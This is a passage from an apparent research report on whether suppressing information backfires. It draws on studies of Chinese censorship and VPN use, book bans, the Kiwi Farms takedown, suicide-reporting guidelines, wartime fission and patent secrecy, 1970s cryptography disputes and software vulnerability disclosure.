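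When the free subscriptions ran out, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew. Fewer than 1% of the students who had received neither the tool nor encouragement bought it at the same discounted price. Chen and Yang conclude that the students' demand for foreign news was latent because they had underestimated its value until they read it. The encouraged students came to rate foreign news more highly and to trust their own government less. But Chen and Yang accept that they can't rule out that the students had formed a habit, or that the payments had helped them make a one-off mental effort.

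They also argue that censorship works partly by keeping people from developing a demand for uncensored information. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it directly, because all the students had grown up with censored media. Students who grew up without censorship might also ignore a foreign newspaper until someone paid them to read it.

The experiment suggests that opponents of censorship need to do more than "tell people where to look," as Yang advised in an article by the American Economic Association. The newsletters told students where to look, but the students' reading hardly changed until they could earn money from it. For dangerous material, this is reassuring about the general public, because most people will not pursue a method of attack just because a lab has mentioned it. The result is much less reassuring about criminals, since they expect a working method to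 make them far more than the experiment's $2.50.

Information also spread only modestly between students. If a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that, at that rate, a censored story would not reach most students even if many more had free access.

### When people notice censorship

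Some of the same students responded to a block without being paid. In April 2016 China blocked the website of *The Economist* after it criticised the country's leaders. Students in the experiment who noticed the block spent significantly more time on the site, which they could reach with a tool they already had. People who notice that a magazine has disappeared are probably already interested in it, so these students were not a random group.

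Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, argues in *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020) that people withstand censorship when they know about it, have an incentive to seek the information and have the resources to get round the obstacle. This account fits the case well. Students who noticed that *The Economist* was missing had all three, while most students with free access had the resources and knew that censorship existed but had little incentive. Roberts and William Hobbs also studied a much larger case, China's sudden block on Instagram, which led many users to get round the firewall.

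Censors can therefore weaken the response by making suppression hard to notice or tedious to overcome. In 2017 testimony to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Roberts described much Chinese censorship as "friction", which works like a tax: people can still get the information, but they have to spend time or money to do so. A slow or missing page gives them less to react against than an order not to read it. This may explain why reactance is easier to produce in a psychology laboratory, where the experimenter makes sure everyone knows about the ban.

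Noticing censorship can also change what people believe about the hidden information. In a 2021 study of Chinese readers, Wong and Liang found that people judged censored news to be more credible, and that exposure to censorship made them less willing to seek help from the government. Readers seem to have taken censorship as a sign that a story was true, and an observer might similarly take a lab's silence as a sign that it has found something. Credibility accounts for much of the damage a political story can do, but believing that a technical method works is not enough to use it.

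More recent work suggests that learning about censorship also hurts the censor by reducing public support. In *Knowing Is Disturbing* (2025), a survey experiment and 50 interviews in China, people who read revealing information about the state's digital controls became less supportive of them. They felt slightly more negative emotion and much less positive emotion. The effects were stronger for surveillance than for censorship, perhaps because being watched feels more personal than missing an article. Lower support doesn't mean that anyone went on to find the missing material.

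### The people these samples miss

These researchers studied students, schoolchildren and other ordinary people, mostly using speeches, films and news, and measured what they wanted, believed or read. People with both the desire and the skill to cause serious harm are so rare that the samples probably contained none. If one person in 10,000 were like this, a random sample as large as Chen and Yang's would have about a 17% chance of including at least one. A researcher would need about 30,000 people for a 95% chance, and far more to measure how such people respond to a ban.

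An average effect also doesn't show how this minority would behave. A conspicuous ban might act as an attention hazard for them, but an experiment that measures only how much people want to hear a speech can't detect that, because it gives participants nothing to search for or build.

Chen and Yang set aside 331 students, 18% of the sample, who were already getting round the firewall before anyone offered them a free tool. These students are the closest thing to determined seekers in any of these studies. They were willing to pay 70% more for uncensored access than the other students, and they came from richer and better-connected families. Many may only have wanted Google or YouTube, and nothing suggests that they were dangerous. But the firewall had stopped the students who cared least, and those who got past it had the most motivation and money.

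## What happened after blocks, bans and takedowns

Few of Chen and Yang's students missed the foreign news that China's firewall had long kept from them. Instagram, by contrast, already had millions of users when the Chinese government blocked it on the mainland on 29 September 2014, three days after protesters in Hong Kong began sit-ins. The government reportedly feared that pictures of police using tear gas would spread. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found that Instagram lost nearly half its active users in China because of the block. The block also led many people to visit, for the first time, websites that the firewall had blocked for years.

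### How a block on Instagram helped Twitter

Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October 2014 that were tagged with a place in mainland China. After China blocked Instagram, anyone posting from the mainland needed a virtual private network (VPN), which gets around the firewall by connecting through a computer abroad. In this sample, an average of 6,368 people a day posted before the block and 3,376 after it, so 53% of the active users kept their access. Those who stayed had been getting more likes and comments than those who left.

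When China blocked Instagram, many of its users there seem to have installed a VPN the same day. On 28 September no VPN was among China's ten most downloaded iPhone apps for productivity, and on the 29th there were four. One of them, VPN Express, went from 1,229th place among iPhone apps to sixth overnight. A VPN that opens Instagram also opens other blocked sites, including Twitter, which China had blocked since 2009. The rate at which people in China created Twitter accounts rose by more than 600% on the day of the Instagram block.

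The timing suggests that these people didn't join Twitter to follow the protests. Twitter use on the mainland hardly changed in the first two days of the protests, and it never jumped in Hong Kong, where people had the most reason to follow events. One newcomer explained that Instagram wasn't working and that Twitter at least had Justin Bieber. Hobbs and Roberts looked at the first ten accounts that each newcomer followed and found that almost 80% were in entertainment, the arts or sport.

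Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People learn to get round a new block to keep up a habit, and the same tool gives them access to material that the censor blocked long before. Instagram lost users after it was blocked, whereas a political backlash or a Streisand effect would have brought it more. People could end up on Twitter without being angry with the government or curious about politics. The tactics that Jansen and Martin list for calming public anger would therefore not stop someone from getting round a block just to see their friends' photographs.

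Some of the newcomers did become interested in politics. Only 1% of their first ten tweets mentioned politics in Hong Kong, compared with 3% for established users, but by their second day they were mentioning it about as often as everyone else. Views of the Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the firewall blocked also surged. Readers turned to pages about Mao Zedong and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, which people who had owned a VPN for years had presumably read already. (Wikipedia's figures cover the whole world, so Hobbs and Roberts could not be sure that these readers were on the mainland.)

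To check for a lasting effect, Hobbs and Roberts looked at people who discussed the July 2017 death of the dissident and Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo in Chinese on Twitter. About three times as many of them as expected had joined in the week after the Instagram block. Sign-ups had been about six times their usual level, so the average newcomer was only half as likely as usual to discuss Liu, but the total still rose because there were so many newcomers.

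The block cut off nearly half of Instagram's active users in China in the week when the authorities most wanted to stop pictures from spreading. Hobbs and Roberts estimate, very roughly, that 30 million people in China used Instagram before the block and 16 million afterwards, though under other assumptions the second figure is 8 million. On the larger estimate, 14 million people lost the site and 16 million could now open anything the firewall blocked, although some of those already had a VPN. The block worked fairly well if the government cared mainly about that week's photographs, but it may have been a mistake if the government cared more about what people would read over the next ten years. From November, the government made VPNs harder to use, perhaps because so many more people had them.

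Although the firewall was only a modest obstacle, it kept nearly all mainland internet users off Twitter until the government's block gave people a reason to get around it. Hobbs and Roberts calculate that about 0.026% of mainland users tweeted on a typical day before the block, compared with 1.7% in Hong Kong, a rate about 65 times as high.

### Do bans make the banned material more popular?

Nabi (2014), in *Resistance Censorship is Futile*, looked for a true Streisand effect in Pakistan and Turkey, using search data and rankings of the most visited websites. Pakistan blocked YouTube indefinitely in September 2012. In Nabi's figures, the site ranked fourth there in September 2011, ninth in May 2013 and eleventh in July 2014. Nabi argues that the ban did not affect YouTube's popularity because it stayed among the country's top 11 sites, but the figures look like a decline, and rankings don't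 show how many visitors the site lost. In Turkey, YouTube rose from eighth place to fifth during a ban that lasted from 2008 to 2010, so many people were getting around the ban. It reached third place only after the ban ended.

The search data fit Nabi's argument better. In February 2008 Pakistan blocked YouTube for a few days over the trailer for *Fitna*, an anti-Islam film by the Dutch politician Geert Wilders, and searches for the title spiked. But the film came out at the end of March and would have attracted searches anyway. In Turkey, a leaked recording in which the prime minister allegedly discussed building permits with a businessman had been online since February 2014. Its daily views jumped in March, when the government blocked Twitter and then YouTube, but Turkey was also about to hold local elections on 30 March.

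Nabi acknowledges that the data are thin. The Turkish recording was the only video with usable viewing figures. In two of the Pakistani cases, people uploaded the material in the same week that the government blocked it, so weekly search figures can't show which event caused the interest. Searches for tools such as VPNs rose with the blocks in both countries, as the gateway effect would predict. These findings are consistent with a Streisand effect, but they fall well short of showing that censorship is futile.

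American libraries allow a better comparison, because researchers can compare banned books with similar books that weren't banned. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) uses lending records for more than 17,000 titles, over 1,500 of which were on lists of banned books. The bans backfired slightly. The banned books circulated 12% more on average, according to Fine Books & Collections (2023).

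The figure may also be higher than it would be for a typical ban. Straight Arrow News' *Banning a book may boost its circulation, small-dollar Republican donations* describes an analysis of the 25 most banned or challenged books, which are the most likely to make the news. The lending records came from a company that supplies public and academic libraries, while many of the bans removed books from schools. The data would therefore include an adult who borrowed a banned novel from a city library out of curiosity, but not a pupil who could no longer find it at school. The politicians behind the bans may not have minded the extra readers, since small donations to Republican candidates rose by 30%.

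Bans also affected books that no one had challenged yet. Education Week (2023) describes a study of school libraries in districts where someone had challenged a book during the 2021–22 school year. These schools were 55% less likely to have bought any of 65 books about LGBTQ characters that came out the following summer. Some of the districts may already have been less inclined to buy such books, so the challenges may not explain the whole gap. When a librarian decides not to order a book, newspapers have no ban to report, so curious readers don't learn of a title to look up.

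### A week of curiosity and months of decline

A takedown can draw more visitors to a site and still do it lasting damage. Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members harass people, many of them transgender, disabled or autistic, and some of their targets have died by suicide. In August 2022, a Canadian trans activist harassed by members started a campaign to make technology companies drop the forum. Cloudflare, which protected it from attacks that flood a website with traffic, withdrew its protection on 3 September. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) found in *No Easy Way Out* that worldwide searches for the forum rose sevenfold and that traffic to its web addresses doubled the next day. Elsewhere they give the peak increase as about 50% in visits and 85% in visitors.

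The surge lasted only a few days. Other companies followed Cloudflare, and the forum was completely offline for a week in September and another in October. Its operators moved from one provider to the next, built their own defences and told members on the messaging service Telegram where to find the site. By the end of October it was stable again, but with only about half its earlier posts, active users and traffic. About 87% of the casual members had left. Of the 5,159 heaviest users, who had written 80% of the posts, around half stayed.

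By a rough calculation, the forum lost far more traffic than it gained. If traffic doubled for five full days, the forum gained five days' worth of normal traffic. If it then ran at half its usual level until the end of December, it lost 57 days' worth. Someone who checked the figures on 4 September would have called the takedown a Streisand effect, but by December the forum was half its former size.

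Visitor numbers can't show whether the forum became less dangerous. Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment outside it, and the committed members who stayed may have been responsible for much of the abuse. The publicity also brought in 1,488 newcomers, whose posts were at first much more toxic than those of the old members, according to software that scores hostile language. After a few weeks, the newcomers' posts were as toxic as everyone else's.

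The decline may not have been permanent either. Vu and colleagues report that in 2023 the forum recovered quickly from further attacks and at some point was as active as before "the interruption", though it's unclear which interruption they mean. From May to July it operated mainly on the dark web, which requires special software to reach, and its return to the ordinary web in late July was unstable. The campaigners had lost interest within weeks of their first success, while the operators kept working. Vu and colleagues conclude that the campaign failed if the campaigners meant to close the forum, but might count as a success if they only meant to hurt it.

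### Quiet removals

Google's removal of search results under Europe's right to be forgotten is a much quieter form of suppression. *Five years of the right to be forgotten*, a paper by Google staff, covers 3.2 million web addresses that people asked the company to hide over five years. 1,000 requesters made 16% of the requests, so some people or firms evidently use the procedure routinely.

The procedure leaves traces. If an article names four people but turns up in searches for only three of them, the fourth probably asked for its removal. Xue and colleagues showed that an activist or a private investigator could use such gaps to discover many hidden links and the people who had requested their removal. Keith Ross, who led the research, nevertheless said that the right "has been largely working". Both can be true, because most people's neighbours and employers will never run such a check.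 But a stalker might, as might an intelligence agency looking for research that had suddenly disappeared.

### Reporting on suicide

These studies measure users, searches and library loans, whereas research on how the media report suicide measures deaths, so it comes closer to answering whether spreading less information can prevent harm. Health organisations ask journalists not to sensationalise a suicide, repeat the story unnecessarily or describe the method, and to tell readers where to find help. Journalists who follow this advice still report the death but leave out some details.

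Some of the evidence for restraint comes from research on how the media report suicide. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 20 studies. Suicides rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%) in the weeks after the media reported that a celebrity had died by suicide. When the reports included the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. General reporting about suicide had no measurable effect. This pattern suggests that prominence and detail do more harm than reporting on suicide in itself, though the results varied a lot between studies, and studies that found an effect may have been more likely to be published.

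There is less evidence that media guidelines prevent suicides. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies from 11 countries or regions. After the guidelines came out, news items were about a third more likely to leave out the method. Only three of the studies measured deaths. Together they show a 3% fall, but the interval runs from a 16% fall to an 11% rise, which is too wide to show whether the guidelines saved lives.

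The best result comes from Austria, which introduced guidelines for reporting on suicide in 1987. Researchers there estimated 81 fewer suicides a year, with an interval from 13 to 149, and the reduction was concentrated where cooperating newspapers had the most readers. Canada's guidelines did not work as well, and Scotti Requena and colleagues suspect that opposition from some journalists was part of the reason.

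In *News for life*, Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr offered German newsrooms online training in 2019, and 22 took part. They estimated that states with participating local newspapers had 17 fewer suicides over the following year than expected from the trend in the other states. They rightly treat this number very cautiously. The trained newsrooms did not publish fewer risky stories overall than the untrained ones, only had fewer days on which many such stories appeared at once, and the pandemic began just as the study was ending.

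Even with these doubts, this is the strongest evidence that restraint reduces harm, because the researchers measured the harm directly and found no sign that the guidelines backfired. Journalists have usually agreed to leave details out, and readers of a careful article don't notice the omission. The comparison with weapons or software flaws is limited, because a person in a crisis may be affected by whatever appears in the day's news, while someone planning an attack can spend months searching for a missing detail.

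### Why the failures are famous

The unseen successes that Jansen and Martin pointed to can make backfires look far more common than they are. For example, no newspaper has become famous for toning down an article about suicide. In an invented case, people make 1,000 attempts to suppress something, and 20 backfire. All 20 reach the news, but only ten of the other 980 come to light, when a historian later finds the documents. Someone who collects the known cases will have 30, and two-thirds of them will be backfires, although the true rate is 2%. When governments open their archives, the records can correct this bias, as happened with wartime patent secrecy.

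Careful researchers face a similar problem, because measuring a block's effect requires a sudden change on a known date, and sudden blocks are the most likely to disrupt people's habits. With Google, China instead slowed the service for years from 2010 and blocked it outright only in 2014. Hobbs and Roberts think this may have been a way to wean people off it. Such gradual pressure is much harder to study because users drift away without a sudden change in the numbers on any one day.

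One well-known failure can then count for more than thousands of unnoticed successes. Mario Costeja González, whose case established the right to be forgotten, is far better known than anyone who used it successfully. iMediaEthics' *Where's the 'Right to be Forgotten'?* recounts the comedian John Oliver's joke that the only thing he knew about the man was the thing the man had wanted to hide.

The equivalent in discussions of AI is "Roko's basilisk". In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. He argued that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to create it, so reading the post would put people in more danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, replied angrily, deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years. Copies survived elsewhere, and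 the ban made the story more attractive to journalists, who could now write about clever people supposedly so frightened of an idea that they had banned any mention of it. Slate published a long article about it in 2014. Yudkowsky later said that he had not thought the argument was correct, but had been appalled that someone who believed an idea could hurt its readers would post it in public.

The deletion clearly backfired as a way of limiting attention. Without it, the post would probably have remained obscure in the forum's archives. Yudkowsky's furious reply also showed readers that an expert took the danger seriously, which gave a strange argument more weight. But the case is weak evidence about dangerous technical information, because the idea distressed some readers but gave nobody the means to hurt anyone else, however widely it spread. It is also a single case, and people remember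 it because the deletion went wrong. Moderators often delete posts without starting an argument, and nobody cites those deletions.

### When suppression backfires

Publicity alone does not produce a Streisand effect. Most people who heard about the Instagram block did not start using Instagram. The larger surges came when publicity introduced people to something they could get within minutes, such as a forum with several working addresses or a novel at the local library.

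Hobbs and Roberts expect the gateway effect when a block is sudden, the blocked service or content has no good substitute, and people run little risk of punishment for getting round the block. Instagram users in China had friends and conversations on the site that they could not move elsewhere, and the authorities did not punish people for using VPNs. Chen and Yang's students could replace foreign news more easily because they had Chinese newspapers.

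Suppressed material stays available only if someone keeps it available after the publicity fades. Kiwi Farms survived because its operators had copies of everything and cared more about restoring the forum than the campaigners did about closing it. Guidelines on reporting suicide face no such opposition when journalists help to write them. Where journalists resisted the guidelines, as in parts of Canada, they achieved less.

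If an AI lab removes a tool people use every day, it may well push them towards less restricted ones. Withholding an unpublished finding is unlikely to have this gateway effect, because no one outside the lab relies on the finding yet.

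## Archives of secret science: fission, wartime patents and early cryptography

Governments often open their archives only decades later, but historians can then compare what one side hid with what the other side knew. They can check whether a secret leaked and whether anyone noticed the lack of publications, though they can't observe what would have happened if the result had been published. Surviving records also favour secrets that mattered. People saved and studied the papers of the atomic bomb project because it produced a bomb, while hardly anyone looks for secret results that proved useless. The cases below therefore illustrate fairly well what can happen when a secret is important, but they can't reliably show how often withholding works.

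### Physicists stop publishing on fission

In December 1938 European scientists discovered that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons to split further nuclei, the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, tried to keep chain-reaction research from Germany. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University in New York, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard raised the idea with him.

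By March 1939 both men had found that fission releases neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Leading British physicists supported the plan, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, which was enough to defeat it. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. His team also feared losing credit and funding, and an inaccurate news release had made them think that the Americans had already published. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and official research began in both countries.

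A second attempt, in 1940, worked much better. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. That element was plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb. But in June the *Physical Review* published a paper by two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step in the process Turner described, without seeing its connection with fission.

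The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee approved the harmless ones and circulated the sensitive ones to a few researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so their authors would not lose credit for being first. Germany was overrunning France at the time, which made the case for secrecy easier to accept. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, without government help.

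### Flyorov notices the silence

Georgy Flyorov had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. In 1942, as a lieutenant in the Red Army, he came across recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon and wrote to Stalin to recommend building a Soviet one. The silence was strong evidence because physicists had published so much on fission before it. (Observers drew similar inferences from missing cryptography papers in 2026, as a later section describes.)

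Flyorov was right, but the Soviet government had other warnings, some earlier. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) had already urged military work on atomic energy, relying mostly on research published abroad. Soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, Soviet spies reported that Britain and the United States were trying to develop a fission weapon. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, say these reports made the Kremlin more interested in its nuclear scientists. Scientific Russia says the army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western project.

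Stalin would therefore probably have learned of the American programme without Flyorov's letter. Flyorov could infer from the silence that a programme existed, but not how to make plutonium or which materials to put in a reactor. *Nuclear Fission* (1986) describes the possibility of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939, so the silence didn't reveal that either. Continued publication would have given the Soviet Union and Germany much more usable information than the silence did.

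### Did the graphite secret matter?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. Fermi agreed only when George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request.

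In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Germany measured a much higher absorption in graphite than Fermi had. The German programme dropped graphite in favour of heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the idea that a simple mistake misled the Germans. They used modern data to recalculate the results in the wartime reports. The main problem was boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can spoil graphite for a reactor.

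| Material | Neutron absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as the equivalent amount of boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| German Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Standard American graphite (AGX) | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| American Speer graphite | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| American graphite purified for the first reactor (AGOT) | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | 0 |

The Germans found the boron themselves. Wilhelm Hanle of the University of Göttingen reported it in April 1941, and an army review in February 1942 acknowledged it but judged that making purer carbon was "practically impossible". The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and gave graphite production the highest wartime priority. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for making steel. Park and colleagues conclude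 that heavy water was a rational choice.

If they are right, the withheld figure mattered less than Weart supposed. The German physicist Werner Heisenberg had already predicted it, about 3 millibarns, in 1939. (Fermi's early measurement was also too low for the graphite he used, almost certainly because of experimental errors.) Publication would have supported Heisenberg's prediction and might have led Bothe to suspect impurities sooner, but it would not have given Germany cleaner coke. But a Siemens manager told Heisenberg after the war that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. If the Germans had believed in graphite, they might have tried harder to get more, although the Americans wanted 250 tons for their large-scale experiment.

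The secrecy also affected future allies. According to Weart, French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 favoured heavy water, and the British followed them in thinking carbon was an unlikely choice. Fermi's result might have changed their minds.

### Eleven thousand secret patents

The fission committee dealt with a small number of papers, while the US Patent Office imposed secrecy on thousands of inventions. From July 1940 it could order an applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm national defence. Anyone who disobeyed risked losing the patent, and from 1941 also faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Gross (2022) estimates in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that the office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 wartime applications. The inventions kept secret included work on radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The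 office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

To test whether the ideas had leaked, Gross tracked 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed during the war, nearly 100 of them from secret patents. He counted how often the words appeared in the text of non-secret patents and in Google's collection of scanned books between 1935 and 1955. Until 1945, writers used the words from secret patents no more than the other new words. In 1945, use of the secret-patent words jumped, and it stayed higher for at least ten years. In the books, words from applications that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such jump.

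Gross also searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 they were about as likely to appear as terms from other patents.

This is good evidence that secrecy kept the ideas out of public view. Officials had picked unusually important inventions, which later patents cited over 1.5 times as often as comparable ones, so their vocabulary would probably have spread faster than average without the secrecy orders. But the patent orders can't explain the whole effect, since the government also classified much of its own military research until the war ended. Word counts also can't detect spying, because a foreign agent who copied a radar application would leave no trace in Google Books.

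Gross found no sign of backfire. The public had little to react to, because the office sent the orders as private letters to people who had no right of appeal and could go to prison for talking.

The orders slowed later invention. When they made a large share of a firm's applications in one technology secret, the firm was more likely to stop patenting in that technology, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government research contracts accounted for most of this effect. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks this is less likely, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

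Gross measured the effect on other inventors by using the fact that most secrecy orders ended at the same time, so an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years but one filed in 1945 for only months. Outside the government's research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after allowing for differences between years and types of technology. The gap came mainly from citations in patents filed three or four years after the original and faded after that, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-up work without permanently suppressing the ideas.

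Gross found no such loss for inventions by government contractors, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share a secret invention with trusted suppliers. If so, limited sharing preserved much of the benefit of publication, at least for firms that already had government connections.

### The dispute over academic cryptography

Patent secrecy worked much less well in the 1970s, when inventors could go to the press. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for people to communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, regarded the technique as classified, even though the two men had worked it out without classified material.

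In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that had published work by Martin Hellman and his colleagues, warning that publishing on cryptography might break arms export law. *Science* magazine discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. The agency's new director, Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress research. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own. That October, Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference while they stood beside him on stage, because Stanford's lawyer thought a professor could better withstand a prosecution. The government took no action.

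Meyer's letter stopped none of the papers and got the field into *The New York Times*. But people also had other reasons to be interested in the field. In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA, a new encryption system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and 7,000 people asked its inventors for the technical report. Most of them would probably have asked for it even if Meyer had never written his letter.

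The Patent Office also issued secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a cheap voice scrambler by three engineers in Seattle. Both orders caused an outcry in the press, and the office withdrew them within months. Even some NSA experts had thought the scrambler order pointless. A declassified history, quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), records an official's objection that it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were public. Inman overruled the objection as a precaution.

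Negotiation worked better than threats. From the early 1980s, researchers could send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and were free to ignore its advice. Wallerstein reports that the agency had reviewed about 46 papers by 1982 and saw a security problem in only two, which it resolved with the authors. This was manageable in a field of a few dozen researchers, though the NSA still worried that it might miss a major breakthrough. The arrangement lasted about ten years, until cryptography had too many uses for the reviews to continue.

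The NSA had more success with the quieter method of limiting the strength of the encryption people used. When IBM designed an encryption standard for government and business in the 1970s, the agency wanted to cut the length of its secret keys from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the final version had 1/256 as many possible keys as a 64-bit one. Academics could still publish stronger methods, but companies mostly built products that followed the standard.

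Inman later said the spread of academic cryptography had done less damage than he feared, because for years few people outside governments wanted to use it. He had also come to share Hellman's worry about poorly protected companies. He said that in hindsight he would have asked how quickly strong encryption could be ready to protect their information.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In March 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing "The H-Bomb Secret", an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, officials offered to rewrite it without the secret parts, and the editors refused. Judge Robert Warren banned publication, first temporarily and then until the case was over. He feared that a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (quoted in *The Evolution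 of Censorship*). While the magazine appealed, several other publications printed their own articles about the bomb. The government dropped the case in September, and *The Progressive* made Morland's article its November cover story.

The ban delayed one article by several months, but it turned that article into international news and encouraged others to write about the subject. Readers could also tell from the lawsuit that Morland was at least partly right. One sworn statement in the case, which the magazine printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, said the article contained "a significant amount" of properly classified information. Without the lawsuit, a foreign weapons designer might have dismissed the article as guesswork by a writer with little scientific training.

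The case clearly increased attention to the design instead of limiting it, but its effect on the spread of weapons is much less clear. Only a few governments could have used the design, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, as well as materials and engineering that few countries have. Most of those governments have kept their archives closed.

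## Software flaws: attacks before and after disclosure

Researchers can count the attacks on a software flaw before and after someone publishes it, because attacks on computers leave records, whereas weapons archives are mostly closed. Attacks usually rise after publication, but some criminals exploit a flaw for months before the public hears of it.

### From discovery to repair

A flaw begins as a programmer's mistake that testers miss, and it stops being dangerous only when every affected computer has the fix. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) gives a timeline of the events in between. The table adapts it to coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker first.

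| Stage | What happens | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher, the maker or a criminal finds the flaw | A criminal who finds it first can attack people who have no defence |
| Private report | The researcher tells the maker, who starts work on a fix | Anyone else who finds the flaw can use it while the maker works |
| Fix | The maker releases a corrected version | The correction gives clues to what was wrong in the old version |
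| Publication | The finder or the maker describes the flaw publicly, often on the day of the fix | Attackers who would never have found the flaw learn of it |
| Installation | Users install the fix over weeks, months or years | Computers without the fix stay open to a flaw that everyone now knows about |

The stages don't always come in this order. Under full disclosure, for example, publication comes before the fix. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw before anyone has disclosed it publicly.

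Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. The team publishes the details at the deadline if there is still no fix, or 30 days after the fix if the maker finishes early (Google Project Zero, 2019). The 30 days give users time to install the fix before attackers can read a full description.

Attackers may hurry if they expect a flaw to become public. In 2011 the attackers who broke into the security company RSA sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw it exploited was disclosed. Bilge and Dumitras believe the attackers were trying to use the file as widely as possible while it still worked.

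### What the attack counts show

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attacks on honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They recorded traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and searched it for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws. At any given time, some of these flaws were still secret, some were public without a fix, and most were public with a fix.

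They compared the changes from one period to the next and concluded that publishing a flaw without a fix added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and that fixing a published flaw removed 0.48. However, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between two periods in January 2003, and the calculation mistakenly treats this fall as a rise. With the sign corrected, the estimated effect of publishing drops to about 0.25 attacks a day, which could easily be chance, and the estimated benefit of the fix disappears.

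Their other estimates don't rely on that calculation. In a regression that compares each flaw with itself over time, attacks rose by 0.11 a day after publication and by another 0.17 once there was a fix. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication if a fix was released at the same time, and 40 days after if it wasn't. Arora and colleagues think fixes help attackers work out how to exploit flaws, and attackers count on many users being slow to install the fixes. A third model, which allows for the time since publication, implies that a fix prevents about 31 attacks a day. That is hard to believe, since the honeypots recorded fewer than one attack a day per flaw on average.

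Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws during the study, so a few bursts of activity could have changed any of these figures. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation. The study gives some reason to think that both publication and fixes attract attackers, but it can't show by how much.

Attack counts also leave out a major benefit of publication, which is that it gets software makers to fix flaws faster. In earlier work, Arora and colleagues found that makers released fixes sooner when a flaw became public early. Bilge and Dumitras likewise note that makers prioritize flaws that are public or about to be.

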